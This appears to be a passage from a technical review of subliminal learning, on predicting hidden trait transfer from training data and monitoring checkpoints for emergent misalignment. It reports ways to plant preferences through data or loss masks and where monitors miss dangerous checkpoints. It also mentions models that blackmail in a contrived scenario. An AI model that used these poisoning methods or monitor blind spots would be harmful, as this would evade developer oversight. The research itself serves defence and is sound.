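Teachers whose trait does not come from a prompt pose a more serious problem, because there may be no true prompt to find. The developers gave teachers an animal preference with a trained steering vector, which they regard as a special case of fine-tuning. SALVE found a prompt naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs, and some of those prompts merely listed it among other words. In another 36 runs, the search tried a prompt that named the animal but selected one that better fitted the numbers the steered teacher had produced,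 so more searching would not have helped.

PHLE takes little compute because it needs no training and only one pass of the scoring model for each pair of answer and hypothesis. A SALVE run on number lists took about 1.5 hours on an A100 GPU, and the other gradient-based searches took between 1.6 and 8.5 hours. In the Nief experiments, training and questioning a student took less time than a SALVE run, so for a model of this size SALVE is useful mainly for suggesting which questions to ask.

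## Predicting the effect of a dataset from activations and gradients

Likelihood tests give evidence about a dataset's source, but a developer about to train on the dataset also needs to know how it will change the model. An auditor who has the student's starting weights can try to predict this before training. One option is to run the dataset through the model and average its activations, which summarise how the model represents the data. Another is to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which training would push the model's weights.

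### Manipulating Data Features

Wang and colleagues call this prediction task Data2Behavior. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), uses the average activation as a preview of training. At each layer l, it takes the activation hᵢ at the last token of each of the n training examples and averages them:

h̄⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

The untrained model then answers test questions, such as which animal is its favourite, while MDF adds this average to its own activation a at every layer:

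ã⁽ˡ⁾ = a⁽ˡ⁾ + αh̄⁽ˡ⁾

MDF adds the average of the training data with strength α, and the predicted rate is the share of answers that name the target. An ordinary steering vector is instead the difference between two contrasting sets of prompts.

The idea is that the average contains a weak trace of the trait along with everything else the examples share, and adding the average repeatedly makes the trace visible. Wang and colleagues tested this on the four datasets that passed the keyword and judge filters. The panda dataset consists of number lists, and the other three contain ordinary requests with short written answers. For comparison, they trained a Qwen3-14B model on each dataset with a rank-64 LoRA adapter. The first three columns of figures below show the percentage of answers that named the target. The last two show differences in percentage points, and the control is a model trained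 on normal data.

| Target | Untrained | Predicted by MDF | After training | Predicted rise over untrained | Observed rise over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 12.6 | 89.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. For Reagan, MDF predicts the right direction but misses most of the effect. For New York, it predicts a rise, but the rate collapsed. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters named pandas 63.4% of the time after training, compared with a prediction of 23.2%.

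MDF is much faster than training. On one A100 GPU, the panda prediction took 449 seconds and the training run 2,519. With a Gemma model, the times were 708 and 7,371 seconds.

### How far to trust the predictions

MDF's predictions are more accurate when the observed changes are measured relative to the control. Most of the New York collapse also occurred in the control, so that part was not due to the bias. All four predicted directions are then right, and the two datasets with the larger predicted rises also had the larger observed ones. A random guess would pick that pair one time in six. The predicted sizes are much less reliable. MDF predicted almost the same rise for pandas and Reagan, but the observed rises differed by a factor of five. The control figures for three of the targets are also approximate, because Wang and colleagues treated small changes as no change.

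The choice of α is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, in practice the highest rate among the strengths at which the model still wrote coherently. They apparently didn't pick the strength that came closest to the trained model's rate, since a lower one would have been closer in the safety tests below. But taking the highest of several noisy results biases the prediction upwards. If eight strengths had the same true rate and each measurement had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest would exceed the true rate by about 2.8 points on average. The procedure also can't predict that training will lower the rate, because α = 0 is one of the strengths tried and gives the untrained model's rate.

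The baseline with random vectors evidently did not get the same treatment, because its rate of naming pandas was 1.7%, and choosing the highest rate from a range that includes zero would have given at least 13.4%. Predictions for normal data are also hard to judge. Wang and colleagues set a prediction to zero if it differed from the untrained rate by less than a threshold. This threshold varied between models and tasks, and they don't report its values.

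They also applied MDF to their safety tests, in which the untrained model gave unsafe responses to adversarial prompts 40.75% of the time.

| Training data | Predicted by MDF (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions without safety topics | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Instructions with safety topics | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 |

MDF correctly ranked the two instruction datasets against each other. It also ranked the two code datasets correctly, but by only 0.2 points. However, it rated both instruction datasets as riskier than both code datasets, and after training the code datasets turned out to be riskier. A developer using MDF to choose among all four would have rejected the two less risky datasets.

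Reversing the sign of α is a useful check, because subtracting a real signal should have the opposite effect from adding it. For the instructions without safety topics, adding the average at strength 2 raised the unsafe rate to 52.10%, while subtracting it left the rate at 40.35%, which supports the method. For the instructions with safety topics, the rate was 47.25% after adding the average and 48.00% after subtracting it, so the rise there probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to the data.

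MDF also needs few examples. At strength 2, it predicted 17.6% whether it averaged over 4 or 256 Reagan examples, although training used 8,747 examples. If the signal were a slight statistical shift, like the extra 747s in the earlier example, four examples would be mostly noise. MDF may instead be responding to something that nearly every answer in the dataset shares, such as tone or length.

All the examples in these datasets came from the biased source, which makes prediction easier. If only a tenth did, the biased part of the average would be a tenth as large. Raising α tenfold would not make up for this, because the model's answers often broke down at α = 3.

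A calibrated version of MDF would start by subtracting the average for neutral data in the same format, which would leave more room to amplify what is specific to the suspect dataset. It would fix α on datasets that play no part in the final test, and use many neutral datasets to measure how far a prediction moves by chance. The remaining step is to learn what a predicted shift means in practice, for example by fitting

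observed rate − control rate = a + b × (predicted rate − neutral prediction) + error

and checking the fit on new datasets, including mixed ones and some that lower the preference. Each data point requires a trained student. At the speed of the panda run, 40 students would take about 28 hours on one GPU, with the controls extra.

The values of a and b would also hold for only one training recipe, because MDF does not account for the adapter's rank, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaks at a middle rank and tends to weaken when the system prompt differs between training and testing, so no single prediction could be right for every recipe. Calibration is therefore most useful to a developer who trains many models the same way.

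### What activations and gradients reveal about number lists

Hadley and Gultepe looked for the trait in the untrained model's activations. They compared its average activations on 512 number lists from a steered teacher with those on 512 lists from the same teacher without steering. The difference did not resemble the teacher's steering vector or raise the probability of words related to the animal, and adding it to the model did not produce a coherent change in preference.

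Gradients gave a better result. Hadley and Gultepe took the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at one layer and averaged it over the tokens the teacher had written. In Gemma, each dataset's gradient clearly matched the vector for its own animal, and steering with the gradient moderately changed the model's preferences. In Llama, the match was weaker and steering had no coherent effect. For prompted teachers, neither activations nor gradients revealed the animal in either model, whether Hadley and Gultepe looked at the words a vector favoured or steered with it.

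A short calculation shows why a gradient can contain a signal that the activations lack. Let h be the activation at a layer, and suppose the teacher is the same model with a small vector εv added there. If g is the gradient of the loss −log p(y | h), averaged over the teacher's answers y, then to first order

−g ≈ εFv

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in h in each direction. Since vᵀFv is never negative, −g never has a negative component along v. If the unmodified model generated the data, ε is zero and so is the average gradient, apart from sampling noise. The gradient therefore isolates the difference between the model's predictions and the teacher's output.

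Activations don't cancel in this way. They mostly reflect what all number lists have in common, and subtracting the control's activations leaves only the effect of reading slightly different numbers. A model reading those numbers need not represent owls, even if a preference for owls influenced the copy that wrote them.

The matrix F also distorts the signal by magnifying the directions that matter most for predicting the next number, so −g may point mostly in directions other than the animal's. This would explain why the match can be real but too weak to reveal the animal to someone who doesn't already have the vector.

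Blank and colleagues found a weak signal in the gradients on data from a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats. They computed gradients at the token that opens the answer, averaged them over 1,024 prompts, and subtracted the teacher-data gradient from the gradient for clean lists. The result had a small positive similarity to the shift that the cat prompt causes in the model's activations. They knew which direction to test because they had the right prompt. Hadley and Gultepe asked the harder question of whether the gradient alone would reveal the animal.

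An auditor who suspects a particular prompt can turn this into a likelihood test. Adding a small multiple of v to the activations changes the loss by approximately

ℓ(h + αv) − ℓ(h) ≈ αg · v

so a gradient that points against v means that steering along v makes the data more probable. Blank and colleagues added the cat vector to the untrained Qwen model, and its loss on the teacher's lists fell from 0.727 to 0.682 per token. That is about a third of the reduction the real prompt gave. The test depends on having the right model. When an OLMo model scored Qwen's number lists, adding OLMo's own vector for the trait made the loss worse.

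In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe GradDiff, a method that does not need a suspected trait. It identified the trait planted in Phantom Transfer, a collection with both poisoned and clean teacher datasets, but an auditor will not always have a clean dataset to compare with. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl rates screens before training as blind or weak for every kind of trait considered, so finding nothing at this stage should not clear a dataset.

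### Whether the two studies conflict

Wang and colleagues conclude that average activations can predict a trait, whereas Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of one in them. Much of the disagreement comes from the data. Three of the four MDF bias datasets contain written answers, in which a teacher's tone or choice of words can leave a trace that another model represents when it reads the answers. Wang and colleagues translated the model's activations into next-token probabilities as it read the New York data. At the start of the examples, the log-probability of "New York City" was about the same as on normal data, but further in it became higher than on normal data. A teacher has far fewer ways to leave such a trace in number lists.

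The panda result is harder to reconcile, because it also comes from number lists written by a prompted teacher. The models and interventions differed, however. MDF adds the whole average at every layer, at the highest strength the model tolerates, while Hadley and Gultepe first subtracted the control data. If a strong disturbance stops the model from giving its usual answers, it may name pandas more often for reasons unrelated to the dataset. The low prediction for normal number lists is evidence against this, but its strength can't be judged without the threshold.

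A trait-transfer matrix would help settle whether the activations contain information about the teacher's animal. An experimenter could add the averages from panda, lion and owl lists, one at a time, to the same model at the same strength and ask about all three animals each time. If the panda lists increase panda answers more than the lion lists do, the activations contain that information. Neither study reports this test for MDF.

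### Per-token influence

Gradients with respect to the weights can also estimate how much each part of a dataset contributes to a behaviour. With a learning rate η, a simple training step on one token yₜ moves the weights by η∇log p(yₜ), where the probability depends on the text before the token. To first order, the step changes the log-probability of answering "elephant" by

η ∇log P(elephant) · ∇log p(yₜ)

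This is the token's influence on the answer. A positive value means that training on the token should make "elephant" more likely, and a negative value means that it should make "elephant" less likely.

*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes two established methods that apply the same idea to whole examples. TracIn adds up the products over several checkpoints, each weighted by its learning rate. LESS uses cosine similarity instead, so that long answers don't dominate because of the size of their gradients. It then selects the top 5% of examples for fine-tuning.

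The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers train with Adam or AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight. In the LoRA experiments by Blank and colleagues, plain gradient descent did not pass on the cat preference, even when it reached a similar training loss to Adam. A small share of the adapter's weights had such large gradients that they swamped the signal. The trait transferred when the researchers froze the roughly one-tenth of weights with the smallest Adam scales and gave all the others the same scale. Other researchers have obtained transfer with plain gradient descent at a well-chosen learning rate, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. The same large gradients could dominate an influence score, so an auditor should apply the optimiser's scaling before multiplying.

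### Changing a favourite animal with random numbers

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (November 2026) used influence scores to create a preference without a teacher. They took 19,990 requests to continue a number list, filled the answers with uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999, and trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on these lists for one pass.

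They used this trained student to score every number in the answers by its influence on naming a target animal rather than 16 others. They computed the scores with Bergson, an open-source library described in *Bergson* (2026). Finally, they trained fresh students on the same lists but masked some of the numbers. The student can still read a masked number but isn't trained to predict it.

The untrained model named elephants 17% of the time. The table shows the rates after training, averaged over five seeds. "Pro-elephant" numbers have the highest scores and "anti-elephant" numbers have the lowest.

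| Numbers masked | 10% masked | 27% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-elephant, scored with the trained student | 50% | 80% | 83% |
| Anti-elephant, scored with the untrained model | 25–28% | 25–28% | 25–28% |
| Pro-elephant, scored with the trained student | 1% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Pro-elephant, scored with the untrained model | 12% | 3% | 1% |
| Random choice | 18–21% | 18–21% | 18–21% |

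Masking 27% of the numbers also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%. Snakes and dragons reached only about 6–8%, and polar bears barely changed.

The scores clearly identify numbers that affect the answer, but the best scores came from a model that had already trained on the data. An auditor who has only the untrained model gets a weaker ranking, particularly for raising a preference, possibly because that model's gradients mostly reflect what it would learn from any of the lists, such as the format, and this hides the differences between individual numbers.

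The experiment also shows that tests of the text can miss a preference passed on through training. The complete lists are random, so no reader or likelihood test could find the preference in them. It comes entirely from the choice of which numbers to train on. An auditor therefore needs the training code and any loss masks as well as the dataset.

### Why single examples are hard to blame

Some of Long and Paulo's numbers scored as strongly pro-elephant even though no biased teacher had produced them. A high score for one token is therefore no evidence of a biased teacher, and it doesn't justify treating the highest-scoring numbers as the cause of a preference and deleting them. An auditor would have to compare the total influence of the suspect dataset with that of neutral data, which amounts to measuring how closely the first update aligns with the trait.

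The influence was also spread across many numbers. When Long and Paulo divided the ranking into tenths and masked one tenth at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% across the ranking. If only a few numbers had accounted for the effect, only the extreme tenths would have mattered. The most effective numbers also differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders when the recipe stayed the same. A list of suspicious numbers from one training run may therefore be of little use in the next.

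Attribution may work better when the tokens have a relevant meaning. In a case study, *Bergson*'s developers used the library to identify tokens carrying hazardous biological knowledge. They then changed the weight of those tokens, and the model's accuracy on a biosecurity benchmark improved.

Influence scores are also limited because they add up the effects of examples at fixed weights. Adding clean data leaves the existing examples' scores unchanged, but it can turn nearly harmless examples into a backdoor, as it did with the German-speaking teacher's number lists. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, report the same effect with archaic bird names and in a digit classifier trained on mislabelled images. Scores from the starting weights cannot capture this interaction, but recomputing them at later checkpoints could capture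 some of it.

Deleting the examples identified as the cause of a behaviour may not remove it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours in a version of Gemini trained only by supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher to write the answers removed both behaviours, but dropping the prompts from the data did not. Other examples from the original teacher may have been enough to pass on the behaviours, while the new teacher's answers may have counteracted those examples. To check an attribution, a developer should therefore train one student without the identified examples and another with a different model's answers to the same prompts.

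## Tracking traits at checkpoints during training

Before training, a developer can only estimate how a dataset will change a model, but once training starts they can save checkpoints and measure the changes. Running a full set of test questions on every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for a quantity inside the model that changes as a trait develops and takes less compute to measure. They usually measure how far the model's activations lie along a particular direction.

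### From contrasting prompts to a trait direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the standard recipe in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps, here with evil as the example trait:

1. The model answers the same questions under a system prompt that asks for evil behaviour and under one that asks for the opposite.
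2. A judge model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass on both.
3. They average the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

Anything the two sets have in common, such as the subject of the questions, mostly cancels out. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction d of length one. To measure checkpoint k, the experimenter runs a fixed set of prompts through it, averages the activations into h̄ₖ, and projects this average onto the direction:

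sₖ = h̄ₖ · d

Δsₖ = sₖ − s₀

Here s₀ is the value for the model before training. A positive Δs means the activations have moved towards the trait, but it doesn't prove that the trait has appeared, because any other change with a component along d also raises the score.

The method assumes that a direction taken from the starting model keeps its meaning as the weights change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this over pretraining, which is much longer than any fine-tuning run, by extracting vectors for evil, flattery, rudeness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but most of the change in direction happened early, and neighbouring checkpoints had similar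 vectors throughout. A fixed direction is therefore a reasonable choice for a short fine-tuning run, although a direction that can steer a model may not accurately measure its behaviour.

### A monitor built on seven traits

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, turned such projections into an alarm. Their target is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. The monitor works as follows:

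1. The operator extracts directions from the starting model for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each trait has five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it. Pairing each prompt with 30 questions gives 150 activations per side, read at the last token before the model answers.
2. Every ten training steps, the operator runs 115 neutral prompts through the checkpoint and averages the activations at the same layer and position.
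3. The operator projects this average onto the seven directions, subtracts the starting values and divides by the size of the starting activation. The result is a drift vector of seven numbers.
4. A regressor, fitted on earlier runs with known outcomes, converts the drift vector into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.
5. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The known outcomes come from a behavioural test in which GPT-4o graded answers to 72 open-ended questions. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers are misaligned. One answer shifts the rate by about 1.4 percentage points, which can change the label of a checkpoint near the threshold.

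Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate regressor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The calibration runs used insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture that included some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. They then tested the monitor on 36 new runs with three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number lists. These runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

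| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.983 |
| Seven traits, linear regression (ridge) | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
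| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits mattered. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for concepts such as formality and warmth, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

A model's distance along the main axis of drift is not enough to predict how often it will give misaligned answers. Two Llama models had moved about the same distance, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, but their seven-number profiles differed. The one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers, and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%.

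The 2.0% false positive rate is probably optimistic. In cross-validation on the calibration data, gradient boosting had a higher AUROC than the random forest (0.916 against 0.889), so an operator could reasonably have chosen it, and it would have flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints. Also, 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from number-list runs that never became dangerous. All five false positives occurred in the other runs, where they made up about 5% of the safe checkpoints. Those runs all later crossed the 6% line, though, so an operator might have welcomed these alarms.

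The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behavioural change, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. An internal signal can still be more sensitive than a behavioural test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a feature linked to a misaligned persona became active when 5% of the training data was incorrect, whereas misaligned answers appeared only at 25% to 75%. It compared models trained on different mixtures, so the result doesn't show how early the feature would appear within a single run.

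Signals that do not measure a specific trait have been less reliable. Earlier work had reported that the gradient spiked and the LoRA adapter suddenly changed direction when misalignment began. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for both signals while training a Qwen model on bad, then good, then bad financial advice. They found no clear gradient spike when misalignment began. The adapter changed direction sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but not in the second, when good advice quickly reversed the misalignment.

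### Harmful content or ordinary drift?

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so Nghiem and colleagues needed to check that the monitor was responding to harmful content. They used a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then trained all four models on both versions.

The dangerous version led to misaligned answers at rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.5% for the safe version. The safe version still caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous version in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The monitor missed 6.2% of all dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of all safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints, which were close to the threshold.

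This is good evidence that the monitor measures more than the amount of training. But the two versions share only their prompts, so differences in length or style could also affect the drift. Rao and colleagues found such a problem in their own experiment, where the good advice was much longer than the bad advice and the model then seemed to resist being misaligned again. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign it a second time.

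### The missing test on unrelated data

Of the three test datasets, the number lists come closest to hidden trait transfer, but they provided no positive cases. They were meant to cause misalignment, yet none of the 12 LoRA runs on them crossed 6%. Every dangerous checkpoint that the monitor caught in the main test came from a model trained on bad advice, which a careful reader could have spotted. Catching a dangerous checkpoint from the number lists would still not have settled whether the monitor can detect hidden trait transfer, because the teacher was not a copy of the student and the data was not entirely unrelated to the trait. Rao and colleagues say that a Claude model prompted to be malicious wrote the lists, and they contain numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

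Some misalignment did appear when Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights on the same lists, and the Llama models ended with an average of 9.3% misaligned answers. The monitor, still calibrated on LoRA runs, missed 23 dangerous checkpoints from Llama and eight from Gemma. Five other detectors that used the same trait directions missed the same numbers. Gemma's final rate was only 3.1%, so some of its eight may reflect noise in the behavioural test. The monitor also missed many dangerous checkpoints from models with all their weights trained on financial advice, but only in Qwen. The Llama result is therefore weak but unfavourable evidence about misalignment from number lists.

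Developers also need calibration data from some runs that went wrong, though these examples need not closely match the new data. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes it has already seen, so it cannot predict a rate above the highest one in its calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the harmful advice and the extreme sports from calibration, Qwen and Gemma had no dangerous examples left and Llama had three. The monitor then missed every dangerous checkpoint in all three models. Mistral still had 65 dangerous examples from insecure code and harmful requests, and the monitor missed only 1.9% of its dangerous checkpoints.

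Other researchers have tracked traits during training on unrelated data. They measured one known trait at a time and did not report how often an alarm based on that measurement would be wrong.

### Rises, reversals and competition

The simplest approach is to track the probability of the trait's name. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, did this for five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The students learned from number lists or worked answers to school mathematics problems, written by teachers with a preference for a particular animal. At fixed checkpoints, the researchers computed the probability that the student would begin its answer with the animal's name, averaged over 50 questions. This probability can also change for reasons unrelated to preference, such as a change in how the student begins its answers.

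The preference often did not grow steadily. In some runs it rose sharply and then fell back, and in others it dropped below its starting value. A test of the final model alone would miss a trait that had appeared and disappeared. That may not matter if the developer plans to release only the final model, but it does if the developer might choose an earlier checkpoint or use one to generate more training data.

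In the control runs, which used neutral data, probabilities also fluctuated, most of all for animals the model already favoured. The correlation between initial probability and fluctuation was 0.83 for mathematics answers and 0.87 for number lists. Each additional 10 percentage points of initial probability went with a rise in standard deviation over the run of about 0.7 points for mathematics answers and about 0.14 points for number lists. An alarm with the same threshold for every trait will therefore go off too easily for traits the model already favours, so it is better to set each trait's threshold from several control runs.

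Related traits can also overtake one another during training. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, the student of a teacher that loved vermilion had similar gains for red, scarlet, crimson and vermilion at step 50, but its gain for red was much larger by the end. An auditor who tested only for vermilion would have detected the transfer early in training and missed it later.

Zhao and Zhong found that early in training, students changed in largely the same way whatever colour their teacher loved. The effective rank of the trait-transfer matrix, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in it, rose from 1.09 at step 43 to 4.74 at step 471. Over the same period, the correlation between the students' changes and those produced by steering with the teachers' prompt vectors rose from 0.15 to 0.74. Early checkpoints can therefore show that a student is changing before they show which trait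 is involved.

### Drift that does not show in behaviour

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tracked both animal preferences and misalignment passed on through number lists. Their probe uses log-probabilities instead of activations. It contains a fixed set of answers, with weights w chosen to separate the model's behaviour under the trait prompt from its behaviour under neutral prompts. If ℓₖ holds the log-probabilities of these answers at checkpoint k, the drift is

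δcₖ = w · (ℓₖ − ℓ₀)

A positive value means that the student, without a trait prompt, now behaves more like the model does with one. The table shows averages for students trained on lists from teachers with the same base model.

| Model and trait | Final drift | Trait in answers before training | Trait in answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | +7.39 | 1.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen, whale | +12.18 | 0.6% | 48.1% |
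| Qwen, misalignment | +1.60 | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama, owl | +7.77 | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama, whale | +4.32 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Llama, misalignment | +0.83 | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The Llama student of the whale-loving teacher had clearly drifted, but it rarely named the whale. A probe like this could reveal a tendency that later training might strengthen. Ordinary training on numbers does not seem to explain the owl results. In a related experiment, students trained on owl lists from a different base model drifted by −2.9 to +2.2, compared with +6.8 to +13.1 for students trained on lists from their own base model.

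The probe can also miss a change in behaviour. When a misaligned Gemma teacher passed its behaviour to a Gemma student, 8.2% of the student's answers were misaligned, but the drift was −0.59, so an operator watching for a positive drift would have missed the problem. Conversely, Llama students drifted further when trained on lists from a misaligned Qwen teacher than on lists from a teacher based on their own model, but behaved no worse.

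Blank and colleagues observed a similar separation in activations, where students learned the steering vector applied to their teacher even when the vector was random and had no meaning that could show in behaviour. Internal drift is therefore evidence that the student is imitating something in the teacher, but the operator needs a behavioural test to find out whether the imitation matters.

Drift is easier to interpret over many steps than over one. Liu and colleagues scored each training example by its log-likelihood ratio between the trait prompt and neutral prompts. The scores correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the drift from a single update on each example. They then split the data into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The groups' average scores correlated much more strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with their students' drift. Part of the increase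 comes from averaging over many examples, which by itself reduces noise. But the result agrees with Kitkana and Arora's finding that barely aligned updates can add up.

### Liminal training and other limits on drift

If a trait builds up through drift, a developer can try to restrict the drift while the student learns its task. Yanagisawa and colleagues call their method liminal training. It adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

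loss = ordinary training loss + λ(t) · KL(starting model ‖ student)

The KL term compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in the teacher's answers. Its weight, λ, is 1 throughout the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero, so the student can learn freely only near the end. Developers can use the method without knowing which trait to look for.

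The table shows average changes across the five models. The preference figures are averages over the checkpoints of a run.

| Training | Preference change, number lists (percentage points) | Preference change, mathematics answers (percentage points) | Gain in mathematics accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral data | 0.0 | −0.2 | 25.2 |
| Biased data, ordinary training | +3.0 | +3.3 | 23.0 |
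| Biased data, liminal training | +0.2 | +0.9 | 22.2 |

Some individual results were weaker than the averages. Under liminal training, Gemma's preference still rose by 4.1 points with the mathematics answers, compared with 13.3 points under ordinary training. Llama's accuracy gain was 7.3 points smaller with liminal training than without it.

By tracking the trait throughout training, Yanagisawa and colleagues could see when the penalty was most useful. In one experiment, the teacher wrote its mathematics answers in French, and the researchers then questioned the student in English. With ordinary training, the student answered in French 74.6% of the time on average over the run, and the rate passed 90% within the first 100 steps. Applying the penalty only in the first pass reduced the average to 7.3%, close to the untrained model's 5.5%. Applying it only in the last pass gave an average of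 39.1% and made the student worse at mathematics. This is not hidden transfer, because the French is visible in the data, but the difference between the schedules was similar for animal preferences.

Stopping training early is a simpler way to limit drift, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models trained to write insecure code, with checkpoints saved every five steps. On average, the models had completed 93% of their learning on the task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could keep an earlier checkpoint and lose little task performance. Yanagisawa and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss levelled off, usually near the end of the first pass through the data, and the students still acquired the animal preference. The two studies used different stopping rules and examined different traits. A developer who stops early should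 choose the checkpoint by measuring the trait, because the loss does not show when the trait appears.

Liu and colleagues penalise drift in one direction only. Their corridor penalty is zero while the probe stays within set limits and increases with the square of any excess. In Qwen, it lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4% without reducing accuracy on the number task. A general KL penalty that achieved the same reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty but not its schedule, which matters in liminal training. The corridor penalty also requires a known trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not test liminal training on misalignment because they could not transfer misalignment reliably.

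A probe is no longer independent evidence once training penalises what it measures. In the corridor experiment, the final drift for misalignment was almost zero, although 6.4% of answers were still misaligned. A developer who uses a probe to restrict training needs a different test to check the result.

### Choices for the operator

The right layer to monitor depends on the model. Nghiem and colleagues steered each model at several layers and chose one where the trait directions changed its answers strongly without making them incoherent. Other layers in the range they tried would have detected misalignment almost as well in Llama and Gemma, but some would have done noticeably worse in Mistral and Qwen.

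The set of traits is harder to simplify. Tracking only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility worked as well as tracking all seven traits. But tracking only harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, which had looked most robust across models in calibration, missed every dangerous Llama checkpoint. An operator has little reason to drop four of the seven directions, since they add almost no overhead.

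Changing the prompts or the training method affects the threshold more than the ranking of checkpoints. The table shows how the seven-trait monitor performed at its original 6% threshold after various changes.

| What differed from calibration | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets only | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 reworded the extraction prompts | 8.8% | 2.0% |
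| All weights trained instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 100% | 0.0% |
| Same Qwen model, with its own calibration runs | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Starting model already misaligned | 100% | 0.0% |

For full training, a threshold of 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers found that value only because they already knew the outcomes. When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm at any threshold they tried. The monitor measures change from the start of the run, so an operator should test the starting model's behaviour separately.

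Longer runs need another adjustment because harmless drift accumulates. In a 626-step run on harmless data, an alarm based only on movement along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues added the step number and a long harmless run to the calibration. The recalibrated alarm flagged at most 2.8% of harmless checkpoints in any model and caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice.

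The right interval between checkpoints depends on how quickly the model changes. In the LoRA runs, drift built up over about 60 steps, so measuring every ten steps was frequent enough. With full training, drift levelled off within the first ten steps, so the first measurement came after most of the change. An operator can save checkpoints more often at the start and less often later. Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm, which matters most when harmful runs are rare.

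The full behavioural test takes 72 written answers and 144 calls to the judge for each checkpoint, whereas the monitor needs only one pass over 115 prompts. But calibrating the monitor takes much more work. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues had to carry out 12 training runs and apply the behavioural test to 156 checkpoints from them. The monitor therefore saves effort only for a developer who will train many similar models. Such a developer should run the behavioural test after every alarm, and on the final model even if there was no alarm. Testing a few unflagged checkpoints at random would also help to find cases the monitor missed.

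## Why unattended real-time monitoring is difficult

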